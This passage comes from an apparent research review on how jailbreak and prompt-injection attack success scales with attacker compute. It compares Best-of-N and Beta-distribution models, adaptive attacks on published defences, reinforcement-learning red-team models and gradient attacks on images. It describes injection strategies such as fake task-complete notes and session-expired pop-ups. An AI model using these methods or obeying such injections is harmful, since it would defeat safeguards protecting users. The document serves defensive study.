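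If each attempt on a target succeeds with probability θ, the target is still unbroken after N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N, which is about e^(−θN) when θ is small. This probability is close to 1 if θ is far below 1/N and close to 0 if θ is far above it. The share of targets still unbroken after N attempts is therefore roughly the share with θ below 1/N, so the growth in attack success at large N depends on how many targets have θ close to zero.

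Now suppose that near zero the density of targets, f(θ), is about cθ^(b−1) for some constants c and b. Averaging over all targets gives

share unbroken = ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)^N f(θ) dθ ≈ cΓ(b)N^(−b)

for large N, where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. This is a power law, although every target on its own follows an exponential. A small b means that many targets are very hard and that success grows slowly.

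In the simplest case, θ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Then b is 1 and the unbroken share is exactly 1/(N + 1), or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. The average θ is 50%, but if every target had that θ, 9 attempts would leave only 0.2% unbroken.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved this result and, under mild conditions, its converse: if the average follows a power law at large N, the targets must pile up near zero in this way. They also reanalyzed the data from Hughes and colleagues and found that success on each individual request followed an exponential, including on Llama 3 8B, which had not fitted the power law. The attack had broken every request on that model within the budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average down.

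The exponent b therefore depends partly on the test set. For the same model and attack, a benchmark with more borderline requests would have a different concentration of per-attempt success rates near zero, and so a different curve.

The many-shot law needs another explanation because the attacker's extra compute changes θ itself. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in a prompt, which suggests that the attack uses a general ability to learn from context. Removing that ability would also make the model less useful.

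### The dispute over the exponent

If the spread of θ determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a modest number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER that does this. It assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the many-shot exponent.) The average θ is α/(α + β), and for large N

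1 − ASR(N) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

In practice Feng and colleagues mostly use a version anchored to a success rate they have already measured at n attempts:

1 − ASR(N) ≈ [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

Using 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. The method requires the number of successes for each request, which developers rarely publish.

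An attack can have a high average θ and a low α, or the reverse, so the ranking of attacks can change with the budget, as it did on the small Llama model in the first section. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal within 15 attempts on GPT-4.1-mini. The ranking of two models could also change with the budget, so one-attempt success rates are an unsafe basis for choosing between them.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that the power law sometimes gives way to something faster. They sampled many replies to each request, with and without an added string that an attack had optimised to weaken the model's refusals. Without the string, the unbroken share fell as a power of the number of samples k. With it, the share for some smaller models followed

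1 − ASR(k) ≈ Ck^(−ν)e^(−μk)

The exponential term dominates once k is well above 1/μ. Halder and colleagues explain μ as the minimum value of θ, the chance that a single attempt at a request produces a harmful reply. Without the attack string, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, so μ is zero and only the power law remains. A strong enough string gives even the safest request some minimum chance of a harmful reply, so repeated sampling quickly succeeds on all requests. On a stronger GPT model, the power law persisted even with an attack.

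*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed exponent and the meaning of the crossover. It borrows a model from the physics of glass, in which particles escape from traps of random depth. Each request has a baseline barrier to a harmful reply, and each random alteration adds a barrier of its own. Averaging over alterations gives each request an effective barrier E, with θ = e^(−E). E roughly follows a bell curve across requests. This makes very small values of θ rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising, approximately in proportion to log N. In Biroli's data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

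Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the test set. With 400 requests, the average is a sum of 400 exponentials. After enough attempts, the hardest request accounts for practically all the remaining survival probability, so the curve becomes that request's exponential. Biroli checked this with random subsets of the requests and found that the crossover moved to larger N as the subsets grew.

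This part of the argument is hard to dispute, since the curve for any finite set of breakable targets must end in an exponential. It could also explain why Halder and colleagues saw the crossover only under strong attacks on weak models. An optimised string raises θ on every request, so the hardest request is broken sooner and the exponential appears within the range they measured. But Biroli's model covers random alterations and excludes optimised strings, so it doesn't directly test their result. Repeating their experiment with several times as many requests would provide a direct test. The crossover should move to larger k if the test set caused it, but stay in place if θ has a real lower bound.

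Biroli's model has forecast more accurately so far, but in a narrow setting. Fitted to at most 100 alterations, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 with a typical error of a factor of 1.2 on two Qwen models. The Beta model was off by factors of about 1.7 and 2. On the smaller Qwen model, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 alterations. Their accuracy differed only where fewer than one request in a thousand should survive, which is less than half a request in a set of 400. SABER forecast well at ten times the range of its data, and Biroli's model did so at a hundred times. For a tester going from 100 attempts to 1,000, the choice of forecasting model probably matters less than the choice of judge.

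Measured attack success can depend heavily on the judge. In Biroli's results, one automated judge marked 4.4% of replies as harmful, while another marked 0.3% of the same replies. A blind human check found that 14% of the replies marked by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% for the second. Such errors accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in a thousand, an attack that never works will appear to break 63% of its targets within 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues reviewed every apparent success by hand for this reason, but few studies with large attempt budgets can do the same.

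### How many attempts really count?

All of these laws treat the N attempts on a target as independent draws. If an attacker's N prompts contain only m distinct ideas, and repeating an idea on the same target always gives the same result, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^m, however large N is. This may explain some of the shortfall on Claude Opus 4.5, since expert testers in the same competition probably had similar ideas.

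In the extreme case m is 1, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in their own experiment in *Depth, Not Breadth*. One of their attacks always turned each request into the same prompt, and they had set the target model's temperature, which controls how random its replies are, to zero. The 100 attempts recorded for each request were therefore one attempt repeated, with small differences caused by how the computer grouped its calculations. Each stored reply looked normal on inspection. They raised the temperature, reran the whole study, and now recommend reporting the number of distinct replies divided by N, which was 0.97 to 1.00 in their corrected main results. A low figure is only a warning, because a filter that blocks every attempt with a standard refusal also produces identical replies.

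Whether a repeated prompt counts as a new attempt also depends on the defence. Zhang and colleagues compared a separate classifier that screens each request with SAGE, a defence that has the target model judge the request before answering it. The classifier gives the same prompt the same verdict each time, so repeating a blocked prompt does not help the attacker. SAGE's verdict is part of the model's randomly sampled output, so each repetition gives the attacker another chance of a favourable verdict.

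| Defence on Gemma-2-9B | Attempts stopped | Requests broken within 100 attempts | Independence would predict at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 12 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| LlamaGuard classifier | 95.6% | 10 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

The classifier let through 22 times as many attempts as SAGE, but slightly fewer requests got past it at least once. Its failures must have been concentrated on a few requests that it often or almost always failed to recognise, while SAGE's were rare and spread over more requests. Retrying helps an attacker much more when failures are rare and spread out.

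An attacker can still get past a classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt by changing the wording. In attacks on Llama-3.1-8B protected by a classifier, repeating the same prompt succeeded on 13 of 100 requests, while varying it succeeded on 57.

Attacks with different wording can also amount to the same attempt. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied PISmith and RL-Hammer, two automated tools that train an attacking model by rewarding it whenever a prompt injection works. Developers use such tools to collect attacks for adversarial training. On 560 practice tasks with the small open model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

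Training on PISmith's injections, the larger collection, produced a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's. He, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on each collection by reinforcement learning and tested it against three unfamiliar attacks. The strongest attack succeeded on 47.5% of test tasks after training on PISmith's injections and on 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

The researchers attribute this to both tools reusing the same few strategies, such as telling the agent that its user's task was already complete. Each tool has a reward or setting meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test their explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the strategy behind each injection, reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies, and scored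 how well the list accounted for attacks from another source. As the collections of injections grew, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 out of 1, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after early training. A third tool, which the researchers rewarded for finding new strategies, reached about 0.6.

The headline figures make the evidence on defence look stronger than it is. There were only 40 test tasks, so the comparison is 19 broken tasks against 11. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken on an unprotected model. PISmith's collection also gave worse results in two of the three other settings, but the differences in all three were only one or two tasks. The finding that strategies level off is better supported, and it is enough to show that a count of successful attacks is a poor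 measure of how many different weaknesses a tester has found.

### What a defender has to do

When targets are identical and the success rate per attempt, p, is small, p must fall tenfold to cancel the gain from ten times as many attempts. When targets differ, the gain also cancels if the per-attempt success rate θ falls tenfold on every target, because each target's chance of surviving N attempts is about e^(−θN), which depends only on the product of θ and N. The constant that has to change differs between the laws.

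| Law | What cancels a tenfold rise in the attacker's budget |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts, identical targets | p falls tenfold |
| Best-of-N | a rises by a factor of 10^b (1.9 if b is 0.28) |
| Beta distribution (SABER) | With α fixed, β rises about tenfold, so average p falls about tenfold |
| Crossover | μ falls tenfold and C rises by a factor of 10^ν |
| Biroli's trap model | The typical θ falls tenfold, with the same relative spread |
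| Many-shot, budget in examples | C rises by a factor of 10^α |

The many-shot case is harsher because a longer prompt makes each try more likely to succeed. If α were 0.3 and K were zero, C would have to double. At a given prompt length, a 10% chance of success would then have to fall to 1%, and a 1% chance to 0.01%.

Two defences that both cut the average p tenfold can give different protection against repeated attempts. Suppose half of a model's targets have a θ of 10% and the other half 0.5%, for an average of 5.25%. One defence divides every target's θ by ten, while another lowers only the easy targets, to 0.5%. Both cut the average roughly tenfold, so they would look about equally good in a one-attempt test. With 1,000 attempts at each target, the attacker breaks 70% of the targets under the first defence and 99% under the second.

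Biroli also concludes that how evenly a defender should protect its targets depends on how many attempts it can prevent by other means, such as closing accounts. If protection varies widely around the same typical θ, more targets are extremely hard to break, which helps against an attacker with a huge budget, but more are also easy to break for an attacker with a small one.

A defender that relies on reasoning has to multiply its reasoning budget by 10^(1/s) to cut p tenfold, where s is the exchange slope. That factor is about 4 to 7 for GPT-OSS-20B, whose slope was between 1.2 and 1.7. For QwQ-32B under prompt injection, whose slope was about 0.2, it is about 100,000, so longer reasoning could not realistically keep up with an attacker who tries more often. These slopes come from average success rates, and it is unknown whether the extra reasoning lowers θ on every target or mainly on the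 easy ones.

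## How much does an attacker gain by adapting to the defence?

The attackers in the previous section mostly sent random variants regardless of how the model replied. An attacker who adapts to the replies can do better. For example, if an agent ignores a planted note because it is unrelated to the user's task, the attacker can make the next note look like a step in that task.

Adapting to the defence can greatly increase an attacker's success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

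### The loop

In most adaptive attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes candidate inputs, scores them by how close they came to working, selects the best, and updates whatever produces the candidates.

| Method | Propose | Score | Select and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Swap tokens in directions the gradients suggest | The target's loss on a chosen reply | Keep the best swaps and repeat |
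| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model writes a candidate | A formula written for each defence | Change the attacking model's weights to favour what scored well |
| Search | A language model rewrites earlier candidates | A critic model's mark from 1 to 10, with comments | Keep a varied pool of the best and show some to the writer |
| Human | A person writes a candidate | Watching what the agent does | Judgement |

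A good score is worth a lot, because a bare yes or no gives the attacker nothing to build on while every attempt fails.

The attack budgets were moderate. In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacking model had 160 tries per target, five in each of 32 sessions. The search attack could send at most 800 queries per scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its attacks at the maximum reasoning budget, so this attacker was already using a lot of inference compute. For the human attack, the researchers ran a public competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They used gradient-based attacks against only one defence and consider them unreliable on language models.

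### Twelve published defences

The table gives results on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated agent jobs. The researchers ran the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model. The static attack is a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. A dash marks defences that the researchers tested on other benchmarks.

| Defence | Extra computation per answer | Static | Adaptive |
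|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | A few prompt tokens | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The user's request, repeated | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | An optimised passage in the prompt | – | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | None (training) | – | 100% |
| StruQ | None (training) | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | None (training) | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | A small classifier | 15% | 90% |
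| PromptGuard | A small classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | A small classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | A proprietary filter | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | A detector model's answer to a test question | – | Over 80% |
| MELON | A second run of the agent | 0% | 89% |

(The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy at the attacker's task, which was about as high as with no defence.)

The most quoted result concerns two prompting defences. Spotlighting marks trusted text to set it apart, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues report static success rates "as low as 1%" for these defences and adaptive rates above 95%. Both figures are correct, but the 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections that let through only 5% of attacks without either defence. On Gemini, the two defences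 barely reduced even the static attack's success, so the adaptive attack had little defence to overcome.

GPT-5 Mini shows more clearly why static tests mislead. The fixed template never worked on it, with or without a defence, so every configuration would have had a perfect score on a static test. The search attack then succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 69% with Prompt Sandwiching and 47% with Spotlighting. The researchers conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but Spotlighting may have added some on this model. The test ran one search on each of 80 scenarios, and the researchers say results vary a lot between searches.

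None of the 12 defences works by making the model reason for longer, so these results do not directly contradict Zaremba and colleagues. MELON comes closest to testing extra inference compute. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the same actions appear in both runs. If the second run doubles the defender's computation, the number of queries the search attack needed gives a rough estimate of how much attacker compute offsets that increase.

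| Base model | Median queries, no defence | Median queries, MELON | Rough slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 20 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 58 | 110 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 13 | −0.1 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 37 | 77 | 1.1 |

These slopes are somewhat too low because the medians exclude scenarios that the attack never broke, and MELON raised the share of those scenarios by 4 to 12 percentage points. Even so, a slope near 1 isn't bad for a defence that researchers generally consider broken. The problem is the absolute number of queries, since a script can easily send 110. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

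People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. Comparing the whole group with the search favours the group, because it had up to several hundred independent starts and the search had one.

The competition also tested some models with and without reasoning. The share of submissions that beat Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with a thinking budget of 16,000 tokens in three of the five undefended challenges and lower in the other two. It rose from 2.9% to 12.8% in one challenge and fell from 28.8% to 10.7% in another. Each challenge was a single scenario, so an average across them would not be meaningful, but reasoning didn't reliably protect against people who could watch the agent and try again.

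### Attackers that reason

In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) scored prompts by how likely the target was to begin its reply with a chosen phrase of agreement, rather than by success or failure. This likelihood changes gradually even while the target keeps refusing. In each of 15 rounds, an attacking model writes 16 prompts. A second model explains why some scored better than others, and a third uses the explanation to rewrite the attacker's instructions. The search follows several sets of instructions at once and returns to an earlier set if the latest changes don't help. Attacking one request takes 240 queries to the target, plus about 1,900 calculations of the score.

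The extra computation partly made up for a weak attacking model. With Vicuna-13B, a small, old model, as the attacker, the method jailbroke Llama 3 8B on 64% of requests. PAIR and TAP, two earlier methods that rewrite prompts without the graded score, succeeded on 20% and 18% with the same attacker. With the stronger Mixtral, the rates rose to 88% for the method, 66% for PAIR and 76% for TAP. The method also kept finding jailbreaks for longer. On Llama 2 7B, 37% of its successes came after the third round, compared with 11% for PAIR, which tended to drift away from the original request after a few refusals.

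OpenAI's o1-preview doesn't reveal the probabilities needed to compute the score, so Sabbaghi and colleagues optimised prompts against three open models together and sent all the prompts to o1-preview. The attack succeeded on 56% of 50 requests, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. They present this as a reply to the idea of defending a model with inference compute, which they say overlooks that attackers can reason too.

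The reply is fair, but it concerns how often the attack succeeds against o1-preview, not how that rate changes with longer reasoning. The experiment did not vary how long o1-preview reasoned, so the result is compatible with longer reasoning helping a great deal or not at all. The same attack succeeded on 86% of requests to GPT-4o and 36% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though neither model reasons at length.

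A general-purpose reasoning model can also run the attack without a search program. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, told four reasoning models to persuade nine targets to answer 70 harmful requests, with ten turns per conversation. The headline success rate of 97.14% counts a request as a success if any attacker got any target to answer it. The rate for individual targets, pooled over the four attackers, ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, and the rate for individual attackers, pooled over the targets, ranged from 12.86% for Qwen3 235B to 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3's messages often revealed its strategy to the target or slipped out of the attacker's role. Sending the requests directly hardly ever worked, but the study didn't test an attacker without reasoning, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning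 from the effect of having a conversation.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, isolate the value of feedback more cleanly. They had one attacking model query a GPT-5-series defender, either making independent attempts or reading each result before writing the next attack. Both methods improved with more queries, but the attacker did better with feedback than without it at the same number of queries, and the gap widened as that number rose. If that holds generally, the curves for independent attempts in the previous section understate what an attacker can do with many queries.

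Other successors use attacker compute differently. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) applies Best-of-N and a branching search to whole strategies instead of individual prompts. *SIR* (2026) attacks agents that operate a computer, with ten runs per task, and reports that working out which defence caused a refusal led to a first success sooner than rewording the same injection. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents design the attack algorithm itself. The best algorithm they designed succeeded every time against SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. These algorithms need access to the target's weights, a requirement the next section covers.

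### Attackers that learn

Search has to start again on each target, whereas reinforcement learning uses the compute in training, after which each new attack needs little. OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest known example of an attacker trained this way. Wallace and colleagues trained it alongside a population of defending models that were also learning, using about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model. On scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported, GPT-Red found more working attacks on GPT-5.1 than the human contestants had.

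Training an attacker against a strong model has an awkward beginning. The usual algorithm compares K attempts at the same target and reinforces the ones that worked. If all K fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare. When each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of a useful group is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With ten attempts per group and an s of one in 10,000, the attacker learns from only about one group in a thousand. Yin and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the training method of *PISmith* (2026) on a model with 4 billion parameters. The model never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra.

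The attacker trained against progressively stronger targets, first GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra. The finished attacker broke 93.8% of test cases on Luna within ten attempts. Skipping Luna during training cut success on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. Starting from GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano cut success on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, because the attacker learned almost nothing from GPT-4o-mini that was useful against Luna.

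A defence that pushes an untrained attacker's success rate close to zero therefore also stops the attacker from learning. But this protection fails if the attacker can practise on slightly weaker models, and here the attacker practised on the developer's own cheaper models before moving on to the target.

The results on GPT-5.6 also depend heavily on the attacker. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them apart from one grading error. Against GPT-Red, which can adapt, its failure rate was below 4%. The 4-billion-parameter attacker succeeded in 18.3% of single attempts on Terra. The tests used different tasks and settings, so these rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and a model will probably appear most robust against the attacker it was trained to resist.

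### When the target is stronger than the attacker

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how attack success changes as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. They removed the attackers' tendency to refuse, then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs using four methods in which one model tries to jailbreak another, including PAIR and TAP. For each pair, they took the best method's success rate on 50 harmful requests, within 25 attempts per request. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

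Stronger models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. The researchers define the capability gap as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The median fit across targets is then

logit(attack success rate) = 1.73δ − 0.79

The most capable attacker in the study scored about 62%. For such an attacker, the formula gives these predictions:

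| Target's exam score | Predicted success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|
| 40% | 68% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 85% | 5% |

At gaps below −3.5, success rates did not exceed 20% on any target. Panfilov and colleagues extend the curve to people by assuming that a human attacker scores 89.8%. This attacker would succeed 31% of the time against an equally capable model but only about 11% of the time against one that scored 95%, so human testers would gradually stop finding successful attacks.

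This formula depends only on the gap between attacker and target, so an attacker that improves as fast as its targets keeps the same success rate. The researchers built this into the model rather than discovering it. The curve also doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend on a better model to raise its exam score. Some targets don't fit the curve. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores suggest, apparently because of heavy safety training.

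More seriously, an exam score may not reliably predict how well a model attacks after special training. The researchers acknowledged this, but noted that attackers trained on one target usually transferred badly to newer ones. The attacker trained by Yin and colleagues is a strong counterexample, at least for prompt injection. It never succeeded against GPT-6-Luna before training, but after training on other models it succeeded in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. Against five other models it had not trained on, its success rate ranged from 21.8% to 95.4%. So the curve probably describes attackers that rely on general ability, and a weak but specialised attacker can do far better than the curve predicts.

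### Cheaper ways to adapt

An attacker can adapt without inventing new jailbreaks. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) started with 70 known jailbreaks and adapted only the choice between them. They treated this as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. The attacker tries one jailbreak on each practice request, notes whether it worked, and gradually favours those that work more often. Testing every jailbreak on every request would take 70 times as many queries.

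After practising on about 9,000 requests, the best version succeeded on an average of 97% of new requests across 15 open-weight models when it could try five jailbreaks per request. With one try, it beat a random choice by 37 percentage points. The benefit was greatest where the best choice wasn't obvious. On GPT-OSS-20B, the jailbreak that did best across all the models worked 6% of the time, while the learned choice worked 49%. The 97% overstates how much the jailbreaks helped, because the models answered 44% of the test requests without one.

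Adaptation can be quick as well as simple. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that browse the web by looking at screenshots. The attack was a pop-up, such as a notice that the user's session had expired, with a button that led somewhere harmful. After each failure, a language model used the defence's output to redesign the pop-up, for at most ten rounds.

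Averaged over the defences, the adaptive attack succeeded about 92% of the time on both kinds of agent in the study. The fixed pop-up already averaged about 81% and 78%, because most of the defences did almost nothing. Adapting mattered against the few defences that had worked. SnapGuard, which looks for visual signs of an injection, held the fixed attack to 15.9% and 24.3%, but the adaptive attack reached 80.6% and 78.3%.

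The researchers then let the defender adapt by retraining a detector on their attack pages. Attack success fell to 0%, but the detector also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups. The 0% is a static result because it covers only the original pages. The attacker did not get another ten rounds to adapt to the retrained detector.

### Is the assumed access realistic?

Adaptive tests favour the attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defence's paper, and let their search attack see how confident each detector was. They also assume large computing resources, and say they are testing whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. A real attacker who plants text on a web page may never learn what the agent did with it, and one who attacks as a customer faces the query limits and account closures mentioned earlier.

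Their reply comes from cryptography, where designers assume that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power. A defence can legitimately rely on the computation needed to break it, but only if that amount is out of reach, and a day on a cluster of graphics processors is within reach. This is a convincing standard for calling something secure, but it is less helpful to a defender who wants to know whether doubling the computation an attacker needs is worth the money.

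The search attack rarely needed close to 800 queries. Its successes took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. Keeping MELON's workings secret also did little to protect it. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

An attacker can also practise on a system other than its target. Pop-ups that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had refined on one agent worked 84% to 95% of the time on two others, with no further queries. GPT-Red practised in a simulation before it attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and also achieved its two other goals.

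However, attacks practised on one model do not always work on another. Shukla and colleagues learned which jailbreaks to use by practising on a small Llama model, but when they tried them on Grok, a commercial system, they succeeded only 21% of the time. Limiting queries and feedback therefore still has some value, especially when the attacker has no similar model to practise on.

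## What changes when the attacker has the model's weights?

Most of the attackers in the previous sections could only send inputs and read the replies. An attacker who has the weights can also use gradients to calculate which small change to an input will do the most damage. Longer reasoning still seems to help against this kind of attacker, but there is less evidence for this, and researchers working on image classifiers have repeatedly thought a defence was strong when attacks had failed only because their gradients were poor. If the weights are public, the attacker may not need gradients, because anyone who runs the model can turn its reasoning off.

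### How gradient attacks work

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers, usually from 0 to 255, which give the strength of each colour at each point. The attacker first chooses a limit, ε, on how far any number may move. With the common limit of 8/255, no number can move by more than 8, which people rarely notice. Projected gradient descent then repeats one update many times:

x₍ᵢ₊₁₎ = Π(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ)))

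Here xᵢ is the image after i steps, and L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the error, and the attacker moves every number by a small amount α in that direction. Π pulls back any number that has passed the limit. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer redefines L to measure how far the model is from giving that answer, then changes the image to reduce L. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used between 100 and 10,000 steps.

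Text is harder to attack this way because a word like "ball" can't be made slightly more like another word. Greedy coordinate gradient, the search described in the first section, deals with this by swapping whole tokens and testing the results. Soft tokens avoid the problem. A language model first converts each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Someone running the model can instead feed in any vector directly, as a soft token, and adjust it by following the gradient, as with an image.

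### Soft tokens and altered images

Zaremba and colleagues tried soft tokens on their arithmetic problems that contain an untrusted span. They collected the model's reasoning on practice problems, at several reasoning lengths. Then they adjusted the soft-token vectors to make that reasoning, followed by the attacker's answer, as likely as possible, and placed the finished vectors in new problems.

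More reasoning helped the defender on nearly all the tasks, though it helped least when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. The attacker could still succeed by using more vectors, and when the vectors were unrestricted, the success rate soon came close to 100%. Unrestricted vectors could grow to more than 1,000 times the size of an ordinary token's vector, so the researchers also tested a version that kept them to the average size. Reasoning helped against this version too, although attacks with enough vectors still worked quite well at the reasoning levels tested. The researchers are less sure of this result because the size limit makes the vectors harder to optimise, and a better search might have done more damage.

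They also tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on a dataset called Attack-Bard. It contains 200 photographs that other researchers had altered, within a limit of 16/255, to fool Google's Bard. The attackers had no access to o1-v, so this was a static attack that used gradients from other models. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% as o1-v reasoned for longer. Even that drop may overstate the gain in security, because the test counts any wrong label as a successful attack and longer reasoning also improved o1-v's accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

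One explanation is that the attack destroys the information the model would need to reason about. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* illustrates this with a test in which three smaller models described the altered photographs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a label from each description. One photograph showed an American coot, a black water bird. A model with no adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. The most robust of the three models described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird at low effort and the right one at high effort.

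### Reasoning may need a robust model to start from

The paper's hypothesis is that a defence based on inference compute works better when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model that has seen many altered images and separately learned to follow instructions may be able to combine the two and follow an instruction about an altered image. If it can't make sense of the image, it can't apply the instruction. The prediction is that extra inference compute should help already robust models more than weaker ones, widening the gap between them.

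The main experiments use three related open models that answer questions about images. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training. For FARE-LLaVA-v1.5, developers retrained only the part that processes images, using small alterations of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 had adversarial training throughout, with alterations of up to 8/255. On four standard tests under attack, the models' average scores were 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5, respectively.

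These models don't reason at length, so the researchers increased inference compute by repeating part of the prompt. In one prompt, they asked for the shape of a football in a photograph and told the model to trust the accompanying text if the two conflicted. The text, "A round soccer ball sits in the grass," appeared up to five times. A white-box attacker altered the image to make the model answer "Cube". The table shows the average number of gradient steps needed to break each model, over four images and three kinds of question, with a maximum of 100 steps.

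| Model | Limit | No rule | Once | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 16/255 | Not broken | Not broken | Not broken | Not broken |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 57.5 | 63.2 |

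At the larger limit, the most robust model went from 25.4 to 63.2 steps and the least robust from 6.2 to 7.4, as the hypothesis predicts. FARE-LLaVA gained more at the smaller limit, where the images were closer to those it was trained on.

Most of Delta2's gain came from including the text once. Going from one repetition to five raised the result from 50.8 steps to 63.2, a rise about the size of its statistical error. A second version of the experiment, which called the ball an "object" and ran everything twice, gives better evidence that repetition helps, with a rise from 39.7 to 61.1. Filling the same space with random tokens had a smaller and more erratic effect, so the content of the text seems to matter.

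But the repeated sentence also contains the right answer. A real defender would not know in advance that the picture shows a round ball. The experiment shows that a robust model can keep using helpful text while someone attacks the image, but not that it can work out the answer by itself.

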